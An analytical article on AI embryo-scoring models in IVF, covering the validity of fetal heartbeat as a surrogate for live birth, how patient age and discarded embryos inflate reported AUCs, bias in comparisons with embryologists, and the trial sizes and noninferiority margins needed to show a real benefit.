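Much of the variation in miscarriage comes from the patient's age, which doesn't affect how one patient's embryos rank against each other. The largest difference between the embryos themselves is probably in their chromosomes, and chromosome errors make an embryo both less likely to implant and more likely to miscarry if it does. *Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which clinics transferred embryos without knowing their chromosome results. More than 98% of the embryos with a whole-chromosome error failed, and almost 90% of the pregnancies they started ended in miscarriage. A model that learns to avoid embryos that don't implant will therefore also avoid many that would miscarry.

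A feature that helped with implantation but not with the later pregnancy would be more of a worry. The outer layer of the blastocyst may be one, since it is the part that attaches to the uterus. Cimadomo and colleagues found that iDAScore gives slightly more weight to the outer layer than to the inner cells. Blastocysts graded C for the inner cells and B for the outer layer scored 5.1 on average, and those with the grades reversed scored 4.6. This difference is small on a scale from 1.0 to 9.9, and it doesn't show that the weighting prevented any births, but it is what one would expect from a model trained on an early event.

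### Scores, miscarriages and births

Researchers can check the second factor directly by scoring embryos whose outcomes they already know. Ueno, Berntsen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning*, using version 1 of iDAScore to score 3,010 blastocysts that a Tokyo clinic had thawed and transferred, one per patient. The patients were 39 years old on average, and the clinic had not tested the embryos' chromosomes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's rates.

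| iDAScore | Sac on scan | Heartbeat at 9 weeks | Live birth | Births per 100 sacs | Births per 100 heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3–9.9 | 58.2% | 50.2% | 43.1% | 74 | 86 |
| 8.7–9.2 | 43.5% | 38.2% | 31.7% | 73 | 83 |
| 7.3–8.6 | 29.3% | 23.6% | 18.7% | 64 | 79 |
| 1.0–7.2 | 15.8% | 11.9% | 9.3% | 59 | 78 |

The chance of reaching a heartbeat and the chance of a birth after that both rise with the score, so there is no sign here of the conflict between embryos A and B. But almost all of the score's connection with births comes from the first step. Embryos in the top group reached a heartbeat 4.2 times as often as those in the bottom group, and those that reached one led to a birth only 1.1 times as often.

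Ueno and colleagues conclude that higher scores are associated with fewer miscarriages, and the total miscarriage rate fell from 41.0% in the bottom score group to 26.0% in the top one. Much of that drop comes from pregnancies in which a sac appeared but a heartbeat never did. iDAScore's training labels already count those pregnancies as failures, so they are weak evidence on whether a heartbeat is a good proxy for a live birth. Losses after the heartbeat fell from 21.7% to 14.2%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17).

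In a larger study, *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored 6,291 single transfers at a hospital in Wuhan that had contributed no training data. They defined clinical pregnancy as a heartbeat four weeks after transfer, which is close to iDAScore's label. From the lowest score group to the highest, clinical pregnancy rose from 44.0% to 70.4% and live birth from 33.2% to 59.8%. About 75% of the pregnancies in the lowest group therefore ended in a birth, against 85% in the highest. The miscarriage rate fell from 23.1% to 13.7%, a difference too large to attribute to chance in a study of this size. However, patients with high-scoring embryos were somewhat younger, and the miscarriage rates are not adjusted for age.

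A third dataset suggests that an embryo's score only weakly predicts whether a pregnancy, once begun, will end in miscarriage. *Deep Learning Models* (Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies of iDAScore, one of which compared the scores of embryos that led to a miscarriage with those that led to a birth. The averages were 6.6 for miscarriages and 6.9 for births, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points in each group. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an embryo that led to a birth would outscore one that led to a miscarriage only about 54% of the time.

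The evidence on embryos with normal chromosomes is harder to interpret. Cimadomo and colleagues scored 808 such embryos that a clinic in Rome had transferred, and the AUC for live birth was 0.66, which they call comparable to embryologists' performance. In Lassen and colleagues' data, the score hardly beat chance at the one clinic that routinely tested embryos' chromosomes. Selntigia and colleagues rely on that result when they call the score's value among normal embryos negligible. But their review also includes the Rome study and a study of 482 transfers of tested embryos, in which scores of 7.8 or below were associated with fewer births and more miscarriages. The studies used different versions of the model and different endpoints, which may explain why their results disagree. If the Rome result holds up, the score reflects something about viability other than whether the chromosomes are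 normal.

All of these studies compare embryos from different patients. In Tokyo, 2,076 of the 3,010 patients had only one blastocyst available, so they had no embryos to rank against each other. The results suggest that fetal heartbeats are a reasonable training label, since a model trained on them did not favor embryos whose pregnancies later failed. But the results can't show that using the model leads to more births.

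### What makes a surrogate endpoint valid

A trial of a new way of selecting embryos has to establish whether a method that raises the pregnancy rate also raises the number of births, which is a question about the treatment rather than the embryo. A trial that stops at pregnancy uses pregnancy as a surrogate endpoint, an intermediate endpoint that stands in for the final outcome.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing. In IVF this comes down to the second factor:

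P(birth given pregnancy, new method) = P(birth given pregnancy, old method)

If the same share of pregnancies leads to a live birth under both methods, births rise in the same proportion as pregnancies. For example, if that share is 80% and a method raises the pregnancy rate from 50% to 55%, the birth rate rises from 40% to 44%.

Checking how well early pregnancy stands in for a live birth is hard, because the patients who become pregnant under one method may differ from those who become pregnant under the other. Wilkinson and Stocking (2021), in *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments*, warn against comparing subgroups that form after randomization, such as patients who became pregnant, because randomization no longer guarantees that they are alike.

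For pregnancy to stand in for birth in a trial, treatments with larger effects on pregnancy must also have larger effects on births. To test this, researchers take many trials that measured both, estimate the two effects in each, and see how well one predicts the other. People often defend a surrogate by citing its correlation with the outcome across patients, but that correlation isn't enough. Pregnancy and birth are bound to correlate across patients, since nobody has a birth without a pregnancy. Wilkinson and Stocking show how a correlation across patients can mislead about the effect of a treatment. Patients who produce a certain number of eggs have the most births, and some clinicians conclude that they should adjust the hormone dose to reach that number. But the extra hormones could make the uterus less receptive and so reduce births.

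In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that suppressed disturbances of heart rhythm. Regulators approved it because patients with these disturbances die of heart problems more often, but later trials showed that the drug increased cardiac deaths. Surrogates sometimes work well too. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood sugar, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*).

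*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging whether a surrogate might mislead: whether the treatment could harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether a third factor could explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together, and whether the treatment could change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another. In IVF, a third factor can't be the whole explanation, because a birth requires a pregnancy. The other two problems are possible. A culture medium might help embryos attach but impair their later growth, or a treatment might produce its extra pregnancies mainly in patients who tend to miscarry.

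However, a full reversal, with more pregnancies but fewer births, would require a large drop in the share of pregnancies that last. In the example with pregnancy rates of 50% and 55%, that share would have to fall from 80% to below about 73%. If all five extra pregnancies per 100 patients miscarried, the birth rate would still be 40%. For it to fall, some patients who would have given birth under the old method would also have to end up without a birth under the new one. Embryo selection could cause this, since it replaces one embryo with another.

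Hsiao and colleagues developed a statistical method that takes the relation between surrogate and outcome from a completed trial, varies it, and calculates how far it would have to shift in a new trial before the treatment did harm. Hsiao and Parast (2026) extend the method to several completed trials in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. Both versions need at least one earlier trial that counted live births.

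### Fertility trials that counted both

The main study of this question in fertility medicine is *Measuring outcomes in fertility trials* (Clarke, van Rumste and colleagues, 2010). It started from 67 Cochrane systematic reviews, 42 of which reported on both pregnancy and live birth. Those 42 covered 654 randomized trials, but only 143 of the trials had data on both endpoints. In those 143, results for pregnancy and live birth agreed closely on whether there was a statistically significant effect (kappa 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94). The ratio of the two endpoints' odds ratios was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.12), so on average they showed effects of about the same size.

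This is good evidence that pregnancy is not a wildly misleading endpoint. But the average ratio could also be near 1 if pregnancy overstated the effect on births in some trials and understated it in others, and the study doesn't report how well the effect on pregnancy predicted the effect on births from one trial to the next. Some agreement is also to be expected, because the births in each trial are a subset of its pregnancies. The estimate is also imprecise relative to the small gains that embryo selection might offer. A rise in the pregnancy rate from 50% to 53% is an odds ratio of 1.13, about as far from 1 as the upper end of the confidence interval.

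The agreement that Clarke and colleagues found for older treatments might not carry over to AI. A model trained on heartbeats searches for whatever best predicts a heartbeat. Most fertility treatments weren't designed that way, so the model is more likely than a drug to find features that matter only for the heartbeat. The studies from Tokyo and Wuhan are useful as a direct check.

More recent results mostly agree with the 2010 study. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* pooled seven trials with 2,244 participants in which doctors put a pregnancy hormone into the uterus before transfer. The odds ratio was 1.04 for clinical pregnancy and 0.99 for live birth, so the treatment had no clear effect on either. *Impact of Endometrial Scratching on IVF/ICSI Outcomes* analyzed trials in which doctors scratched the lining of the uterus, and found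 a 9% relative increase in pregnancies and a 12% increase in births.

Single trials can give different results for pregnancy and birth. *Lifestyle intervention before and during fertility treatment in women with obesity* reports pregnancies in 31 of 51 women who received the program and 22 of 57 who didn't, a statistically significant difference. There were 26 births in the program group and 21 in the other, which was not a significant difference (risk ratio 1.38, 0.90 to 2.13). Judged by pregnancy alone, the program would have looked like a success. It may well work, since the estimate for births is also favorable, but five pregnancies in the program group and one in the other did not lead to a birth, and these numbers are too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

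### What a count of births leaves out

Live birth is also a proxy if the outcome patients want is a healthy child. In the Tokyo study, 4 of the 71 babies from the lowest score group (5.6%) had a congenital malformation, compared with 4.0% of babies from the highest, but the difference was not significant. Ma and colleagues found no significant differences between score groups in birth weight, prematurity or birth defects among about 3,000 births. This makes a large difference between the groups in health at birth unlikely, but neither study followed the children as they grew up.

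Ma and colleagues found that 61.2% of single babies from the highest-scoring embryos were boys, compared with 48.2% of those from the lowest-scoring. The Tokyo figures differ in the same direction (52.2% and 43.7%), but that could be chance. The model doesn't seem to cause the pattern, because it also appears when embryos are selected by eye. Ma and colleagues cite one study in which 72% of the blastocysts with the best manual grades were male. One explanation is that male embryos divide faster, perhaps because female embryos use energy to switch off their second X chromosome.

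If female embryos develop more slowly for reasons unrelated to viability, a model that scores faster embryos higher will rank a healthy female embryo below an equally healthy male one. This wouldn't lower the birth rate, so a trial that measured only births wouldn't detect it. The size of the effect is unknown because the Wuhan embryologists chose embryos by Gardner grade, and nobody had used the model to choose them. Ma and colleagues call for a randomized trial of selection by the model.

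The best example of an early gain that came with a worse result for babies is a trial of culture media, the fluids in which embryos grow. In *Influence of embryo culture medium (G5 and HTF) on pregnancy*, Kleijkers, Mantikou and colleagues randomized 836 couples in the Netherlands to G5 or HTF. G5 led to more clinical pregnancies (47.7% against 40.1%) and probably more births (44.1% against 37.9%, P = 0.08). But the G5 babies were 158 g lighter on average, and 14 of 163 single babies were born preterm, compared with 3 of 137 with HTF. The G5 babies were still lighter after adjustment for the length of the pregnancy.

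Other studies of G5 are mixed. Bick, Nielsen and Knudsen (2021), in *Embryo Culture Media Influence on Live Birth Rate and Birthweight after IVF/ICSI*, found six that reported birth weight. Two found lighter babies with G5, one found heavier babies, and three found no clear difference. However, the studies compared G5 with different media. *Effects of different embryo culture media on birthweight following assisted reproductive technology* also found differences between media in a large cohort, with G5 babies heavier than those from a third medium. Such effects may last, since *Do We Pay Enough Attention to Culture Conditions* reports that children from two other media still differed in weight at age two.

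Few trials are set up to record what happens after early pregnancy. *Developing a core outcome set for future infertility research* lists major congenital anomalies among the outcomes that every infertility trial should report. *Assessing the uptake of infertility core outcome set* found that, of the recommended outcomes, those for pregnancy had a reporting level of 13.5% in IVF trials' registry entries and those for newborns had 5.5%.

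### Twins and clinic success rates

Fertility medicine has already used the wrong measure of success once, with harmful results. Patients compare clinics by their success rates, which a 1992 law requires US clinics to report. When the rate is pregnancies per cycle, the easiest way for a clinic to raise it is to transfer more embryos at once.

Suppose 100 patients have two embryos each, and each embryo has an independent 30% chance of implanting. A clinic that transfers both embryos together gets 51 pregnancies, 9 of them with twins. A second clinic transfers one embryo to each patient, then the other to the 70 who didn't become pregnant. It gets 30 pregnancies and then 21, also 51 in total. None are twins (unless an embryo splits), and 30 patients still have a frozen embryo. The second clinic's practice is better, but because it needed 170 transfers, its published pregnancy rate is 30% per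 transfer, compared with 51% for the first clinic.

Twin pregnancies are riskier than single ones for both babies and mothers. In the Dutch trial, according to figures in Bick and colleagues, twins weighed about 2,270 g on average and single babies 3,300 to 3,480 g. Doctors class anything under 2,500 g as low birth weight. More than half of twins arrive before 37 weeks, and preterm babies more often need intensive care, die or have lasting disabilities. Mothers of twins face a higher risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), heavy bleeding and cesarean delivery.

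Counting live births instead of pregnancies would still have rewarded the transfer of two embryos, because a twin delivery counts as a success in both measures. In 2003 the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology recommended counting births of single babies instead. The British regulator divides births by the number of embryos transferred, which also removes the reward, since 100 double transfers count as 200 embryos. The choice between counting per transfer and per patient also matters in trials of embryo selection.

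### The case for counting pregnancies

Researchers who end their trials at pregnancy have practical reasons. They get a result about eight months sooner, and *Improving the reporting of clinical trials of infertility treatments* (2014) notes that other providers usually take over the patient's care before the birth, so trials lose track of some participants. According to an early abstract of the study by Clarke and colleagues, the cost of following patients to birth also limits the size and number of trials.

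A trial also has more statistical power when it measures pregnancies instead of live births. It needs about 1,560 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pregnancy rate from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. If 80% of pregnancies end in a live birth, the same improvement raises the live birth rate from 40% to 44%, and detecting that requires about 2,390 patients per group, roughly 50% more.

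These savings could pay for larger trials, but in *The presence, clarity, and consistency of definitions in pregnancy outcomes*, trials that stopped at clinical pregnancy or earlier were smaller, with a median of 113 patients against 179 for trials that reported births. The trials that stopped early were also less likely to be registered in advance (37% against 71%), and without registration it is easier to publish only the endpoint with the best result. Teams with little money probably choose both a cheap endpoint and a small sample, so the choice of endpoint may not be why these trials were smaller. Still, the cost argument for early endpoints would be more convincing if the trials that saved money had used it to recruit more patients.

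The case for using early pregnancy in place of live birth is stronger for training a model than for testing one. Birth labels take longer to collect and are less complete, and they would only add information about which early pregnancies lead to a live birth. The chance of that seems to vary much less with an embryo's appearance than the chance of early pregnancy does. A trial, however, is supposed to detect cases where early pregnancy is a poor proxy for live birth, and it can't do that if early pregnancy is also its endpoint.

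Wilkinson and Stocking sensibly suggest that researchers can abandon a treatment without waiting for births if it doesn't improve a well-chosen early endpoint, but should treat an improvement only as a reason to run the larger trial. They also see merit in a proposal to count pregnancies that reach 12 weeks, since few losses occur after that. This would remove most of the wait and most of the error. It may suit older patients less well, because in the Tokyo study, where the average age was 39, 14% to 22% of pregnancies with a heartbeat at nine weeks didn't end in a birth.

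## Why retrospective accuracy overstates the gain

A model trained to predict fetal heartbeat can do well on past transfers and still be little help in choosing among one patient's embryos. Most developers report a pooled AUC, calculated over embryos from many patients. The relevant measure for choosing is the within-cohort AUC, the probability that the model ranks a viable embryo above a nonviable one from the same patient. Researchers can seldom measure it because, as Kragh and Karstoft point out, clinics transfer a patient's embryos one after another and stop at the first pregnancy, so the outcomes of most of the cohort remain unknown.

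Chromosome tests are an exception, because they give a result for every tested embryo at once. Maresca and colleagues report that a model called ERICA ranked a chromosomally normal embryo first in 78.9% of cases. But a normal chromosome count is another proxy, and a clinic that already has the test results doesn't need a model to predict them.

### How age raises the pooled AUC

Age alone can produce a respectable pooled AUC. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients have one transfer each, and 50 of the younger patients and 10 of the older ones give birth. A model that uses only age group gives every younger patient's embryo the higher score. The 60 successes and 140 failures form 8,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The model ranks 4,500 of these (50 × 90) correctly, because the success belongs to a younger patient and the failure to an older one. It ranks 500 incorrectly, because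 the success belongs to an older patient and the failure to a younger one. The other 3,400 pairs are ties within an age group and count half, so the AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74.

AUC = (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 ≈ 0.74

Within any one patient's cohort, the same model gives every embryo an identical score, so its AUC there is exactly 0.5.

Real data look much like this example. Sayed, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting IVF live-birth probability using time-lapse data*, studied 1,506 treatment cycles at a Norwegian clinic that transferred embryos on day 2. Their basic model, which used the timing of the first cell divisions and whether any cell had more than one nucleus, had an AUC of 0.641 for live birth. Adding the patient's age raised it to 0.745. Age alone had an AUC of 0.735, although the researchers did not correct that figure for overfitting as they did the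 other two.

Sayed and colleagues then checked how much of the improvement from adding age remained when age did not vary. They divided the embryos into nine subsets by age and score, and replaced each patient's real age with the average for her age group. The gain largely disappeared. In the middle subset, for example, the AUC was 0.631 with real ages, 0.515 with average ages and 0.523 for the model without age. They recommend the model with age for telling patients their chances and the model without it for choosing embryos. In *Comparing performance between clinics of an embryo evaluation algorithm*, Johansen, Parner and colleagues (2023) write that no study had shown that adding age helps a model pick the best embryo within a treatment cycle.

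Leaving age out of a model's inputs doesn't completely remove its influence, because older eggs tend to produce worse-looking embryos. The Israeli company AIVF has a model that scores embryos from images alone. In *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation*, Gilboa, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested it at seven clinics that had supplied no training data. Transferred embryos had an average score of 6.43 when the eggs came from women under 35, and 4.67 when they came from women aged 41 to 43. The lower scores are justified, since the older group's embryos succeeded less often. But this difference between age groups raises the pooled AUC without helping a 42-year-old patient choose among her own embryos. Age can't explain all of the model's accuracy, because successful embryos also had higher average scores than failed ones within each age group.

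A model's apparent accuracy also varies between clinics, partly because their patients differ. Johansen and colleagues applied iDAScore version 1 to 4,805 single transfers at four clinics and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. When they weighted the embryos so that every clinic had the same age distribution, the range became 0.60 to 0.71, and the variance between clinics fell by only 16%. Most of the variation therefore had causes other than age, such as differences in how the clinics chose and transferred embryos.

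### How discarded embryos raise it further

The early model IVY is the best-known case of a misleadingly high AUC. Tran and colleagues published it in 2019, using time-lapse videos from eight clinics in four countries. *Time-lapse technology for embryo culture and selection* gives its AUC for predicting a fetal heartbeat as 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.94). A reader could easily mistake this for near-perfect accuracy at picking the right embryo.

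The makeup of IVY's dataset suggests that its retrospective accuracy overstates the gain. According to Berntsen and colleagues, who later built iDAScore partly with data from the same clinics, the dataset had 8,836 embryos. Clinics had transferred only 1,773 of them, and 694 of those led to a heartbeat. Tran and colleagues counted the 7,063 untransferred embryos as failures. Clinics had not transferred these, for instance because fertilization had failed or the embryo looked grossly abnormal, and they made up 87% of all the failures.

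A pooled AUC is an average over pairs, so it can be split according to which kind of failure is in the pair. Imagine a model that recognizes every discarded embryo but can only flip a coin between two transferred ones. With IVY's data, its AUC would be

0.867 × 1 + 0.133 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93.

This matches IVY's AUC. The same calculation for iDAScore version 1, where discards are 91% of the failures, gives 0.95, the same AUC its developers found on all embryos. Neither model was guessing at random among transferred embryos, since iDAScore did better than chance on them and no model recognizes discards perfectly. But a model could reach either AUC with no ability to choose between embryos that a clinic would consider transferring.

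Later studies have reported both figures, and the difference is large.

| Model and test data | AUC, all embryos | AUC, transferred embryos only |
|---|---|---|
| iDAScore version 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| iDAScore version 2.0, day 5 or later | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| AIVF, clinics that also supplied training data | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AIVF, new clinics | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The gap is smaller for AIVF's model, probably in part because transferred embryos made up more of its test data. Adding failures to the test data raises the AUC when they are easier to recognize than those already there, but adding ten times as many of the same kind would leave it unchanged. Kragh and Karstoft explain that some critics are therefore mistaken in blaming the inflated figures on the number of failures alone.

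Berntsen and colleagues argue that both figures are worth reporting, because a clinic that wants software to sort every embryo in the incubator needs it to recognize the hopeless ones. This is a fair point about saving labor, but discarded embryos count as failures only because an embryologist rejected them, so recognizing them doesn't help show that the software chooses better than an embryologist.

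Comparing embryos within each patient's cohort can still overstate accuracy if most of the cohort was discarded. Lassen and colleagues took treatments with at least one embryo that had led to a heartbeat and checked how often such an embryo had the highest score. It did in 83% to 86% of treatments, depending on the patient's age group, but the comparison was mostly with embryos that the clinic had discarded. The dataset left out embryos that were still frozen, which would often have been the closest in quality to the successful one.

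### When embryologists chose the test cases

Restricting the test to transferred embryos removes the easy failures, but it also biases comparisons between the model and embryologists. Clinics have results only for the embryos that embryologists chose, so the test has selective labels, as the training data does. Kragh and Karstoft showed by simulation that this selection makes a new model look better than the embryologists even when the two are equally good.

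A simulation included 1,000 embryos, of which 400 would succeed and 600 would fail. Two scoring methods each gave every embryo a score between 0 and 1. For both methods, the scores of the successful embryos were centered on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and those of the failures on 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The methods were therefore equally accurate, each with an AUC of 0.76 over all 1,000 embryos.

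One method's scores then replaced the embryologists' choice of which embryos to transfer. Embryos that scored above 0.5 were transferred, and the rest had no recorded result. Kragh and Karstoft recalculated both AUCs using only the transferred embryos, and repeated this for different degrees of correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Correlation between the scores | Embryologists' AUC, transferred embryos | New model's AUC, transferred embryos |
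|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The embryologists' AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.59 because every failure left in the data is an embryo they scored too high. The new model makes just as many mistakes, but many of them involve embryos that the embryologists rejected, which have no recorded results. In the extreme case where a clinic transferred only top-grade blastocysts, all the transferred embryos would have the same grade, so grading would have an AUC of 0.5 however useful it had been in choosing them.

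The bias grows when embryologists are stricter and when the model's scores correlate less with theirs. It doesn't depend on the exact cutoff of 0.5, which no clinic uses. It also remains when researchers compare the model with a method somewhat different from the clinic's, as long as the two methods are correlated. Switching from AUC to another measure doesn't remove it either. At a correlation of 0.25, the embryologists were 60% accurate on transferred embryos, while the equally good model was 71% accurate.

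Kragh and Karstoft list eight published comparisons that don't mention this bias, three of which reported a statistically significant advantage over embryologists. The size of the bias in real studies is hard to know. Trained models and embryologists often agree, which suggests the bias is usually smaller than the 15-point gap at a correlation of 0.25. But real differences between methods are small too. Lassen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.694 for iDAScore 2.0 and 0.645 for KIDScore, an older system in which embryologists enter timings and grades by hand. Some clinics in the data for iDAScore's first version had used KIDScore to choose embryos. If clinics in this dataset did too, as seems likely, that selection could explain part of iDAScore's 5-point lead.

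### Two tests against embryologists

Researchers can get closer to the real decision by giving embryologists and a model the same small sets of embryos and asking each to pick one. Alife did this for Embryo Predict in a study called ROVER, which the FDA clearance summary describes. The company combined 438 transferred embryos whose results it knew into 1,257 simulated patient panels. The embryos in a panel came from different patients, but Alife matched them on age category, race and whether they had passed a chromosome test. This matching removes most of the advantage a model gets from age. Five embryologists, who didn't know the results or the model's scores, each chose an embryo from every panel.

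The model's choices had led to a pregnancy in 62.3% of panels, and the embryologists' choices in 61.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.3 to 3.9 percentage points, which was enough for Alife to show that the model was not much worse than the embryologists.

However, 274 of the 438 embryos (62.6%) had led to a pregnancy. Picking at random from each panel would have about the same success rate if every embryo appeared equally often. The summary doesn't report how often each one appeared, so the rate for random picking could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, there is no sign that either the model or the embryologists did better than chance. The published intervals also look too narrow. They match intervals calculated for 1,257 unrelated patients, but each embryo appeared in about six panels or more on average, so a few unusual embryos could have affected many of the results.

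Alife's best result comes from the 255 panels in which all five embryologists picked the same embryo and the model picked another. The model's picks led to 161 pregnancies (63.1%) and the embryologists' to 139 (54.5%). Over all 1,257 panels, though, the model's picks led to 783 pregnancies and the embryologists' to an average of 766, a lead of only about 17. The model must therefore have been about 5 pregnancies behind in the 435 panels where the embryologists disagreed, which is where a clinic would most want help. The FDA summary cautions against treating these secondary comparisons as statistically significant, because Alife did not adjust for making several of them.

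Embryologists had already used grades to choose the embryos in ROVER from their original cohorts, so the panels test only whether assessing them by eye again adds anything. ROVER therefore doesn't show that grading by eye is useless. By Kragh and Karstoft's argument, the earlier selection also puts the five embryologists at a disadvantage against the model.

*Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* is more favorable to AI. It tested EMBRYOAID, a model from the Polish company MIM Fertility, on 1,681 pairs of transferred day-5 embryos from six clinics. Each pair had one success and one failure, and the task was to pick the success from a single photograph of each embryo. The model chose correctly in 70.1% of pairs. The 20 embryologists, who had 2 to 37 years of experience, scored from 64.2% to 68.9%, and the more experienced ones did no better. The model's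 lead was statistically significant against 14 of the 20.

The lead shrinks when the embryologists' judgments are combined. The majority vote of all 20 on each pair scored 69.5%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and the model agreed with the majority on 86.4% of pairs. So the model may be using much the same information as a typical embryologist, only more consistently. That consistency could be useful, since a clinic can't ask 20 embryologists about every patient, but it is a more modest achievement than finding signs of viability that people miss.

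For 1,237 of the pairs, success meant only a positive pregnancy test. On the other 444, where it meant a live birth, the model scored 67.6% and the embryologists scored 60.4% to 67.4%.

Two features of the EMBRYOAID study probably make the model look better than it is. Embryologists had chosen all 3,362 embryos for transfer, so the comparison is biased against them. The researchers also matched the pairs only by clinic, so a success from a 30-year-old could be paired with a failure from a 40-year-old. Both the model and the embryologists could benefit from visible signs of age in such pairs, but not within a real cohort. The 70.1% is a pooled AUC calculated another way, and the researchers' ordinary calculation gave 0.70.

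### What a better AUC is worth

Real cohorts also differ from these pairs in that they don't always contain one success and one failure. Suppose a patient has two embryos, and each is viable with probability p, independently of the other. "Viable" here means that the embryo would lead to a pregnancy if transferred. With probability p², both are viable and any choice succeeds. With probability (1 − p)², neither is viable and every choice fails. Only in the remaining cases, with probability 2p(1 − p), does the choice matter, and the model then picks the right embryo with probability A, its within-cohort AUC. The chance that the first transfer succeeds is therefore

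success = p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

With p = 0.45, the choice matters for 49.5% of patients.

| Within-cohort AUC | Success of the first transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 45.0% |
| 0.60 | 50.0% |
| 0.65 | 52.4% |
| 0.70 | 54.9% |
| 1.00 (perfect choice) | 69.8% |

Choosing at an AUC of 0.60 is already 5 points better than choosing at random. If embryologists are at 0.60 and a model reaches 0.65, the model adds another 2.5 percentage points, because 0.495 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025. A gain of this size would matter to patients, as it means one more pregnancy from every 40 first transfers. But it is very hard to detect. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group of a trial, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, is

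n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two success rates. For 49.95% and 52.43%, it gives about 6,400 patients per group, or 12,800 in all. That is 12 times the size of the trial by Illingworth and colleagues.

The formula also applies to the two reader studies. EMBRYOAID beat the average embryologist by 2.4 points. If that whole lead carried over to choices within a cohort, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to the pregnancy rate at p = 0.45, and a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients per group to detect it.

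Embryo Predict had a pooled AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 in the company's randomized trial, LOTUS. If it had chosen that well within ROVER's panels, its picks from two-embryo panels with a 62.6% success rate should have produced pregnancies about 73% of the time, and its picks from larger panels more often. The actual rate was 62.3%. The embryos in the two studies may have differed, but some drop in accuracy is expected because Embryo Predict's score includes the patient's age and ROVER matched the panels on age.

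Better ranking helps more when a patient has more embryos, because at least one is more likely to be viable and more nonviable embryos could be ranked above it. For a patient with five embryos instead of two, each still viable with probability 0.45, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.65 raises the success rate of the first transfer from about 55% to about 60%. This assumes that the scores of viable and nonviable embryos follow bell curves of equal width. The gain is about twice as large as with two embryos, and a trial could detect it with about 1,400 patients per group. Trials that admit only patients with many embryos are therefore more likely to find a benefit, but their results would overstate the benefit for patients with two embryos.

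Similarity within a cohort has the opposite effect. A patient's embryos share parents and a uterus, so they are more likely than unrelated embryos to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two embryos' results is r, the share of patients for whom the choice matters falls from 2p(1 − p) to 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). With an illustrative r of 0.3, the gain from the same improvement in AUC drops from 2.5 points to 1.7, and the required trial size doubles to about 13,000 patients per group.

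Similar embryos are also harder to rank, which lowers the AUC itself. When Berntsen and colleagues tested iDAScore on clinics left out of its training, the two lowest AUCs, 0.60 and 0.63, came from clinics with young patients. The developers think that most of the embryos transferred there were top-quality blastocysts that differed little from one another. The AUC also falls when a clinic transfers only embryos that have passed a chromosome test.

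If each of an older patient's embryos has only a 10% chance of success, the choice between two embryos matters for just 18% of such patients, and raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.65 increases the success rate by less than one percentage point. Yet models tend to have their highest pooled AUCs in older patients.

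## Randomized trials of AI embryo selection

Two multicenter randomized trials have compared AI embryo selection with standard morphology grading. One tested Vitrolife's iDAScore and missed its target. The other, LOTUS, tested Alife's Embryo Predict and met its target. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026), a review from September, still counts only these two trials and calls their results "divergent". The verdicts differ mostly because LOTUS's target allowed twice as large a loss of pregnancies. Neither trial showed that patients do better when software helps choose the embryo.

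### Noninferiority testing

In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming that two treatments work equally well and look for evidence against that. Finding none doesn't show that the treatments are equal, because a very small trial would rarely find any even if they differed. In a noninferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new method is worse by at least a certain amount, called the noninferiority margin, and need enough evidence to reject that assumption. They set the margin before the trial begins. It is the largest loss they would accept in return for the new method's other advantages, such as speed.

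Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two success rates. A good approximation is

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂],

where s₁ and s₂ are the success rates with the new and the old method, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the new method counts as noninferior if the whole interval lies above −5. If the whole interval lies above 0, the new method is better, and if it all lies below −5, the new method is unacceptably worse. An interval that contains −5 leaves the question open. Researchers then write that they "could not demonstrate noninferiority", which readers easily mistake for a finding that the new method is worse.

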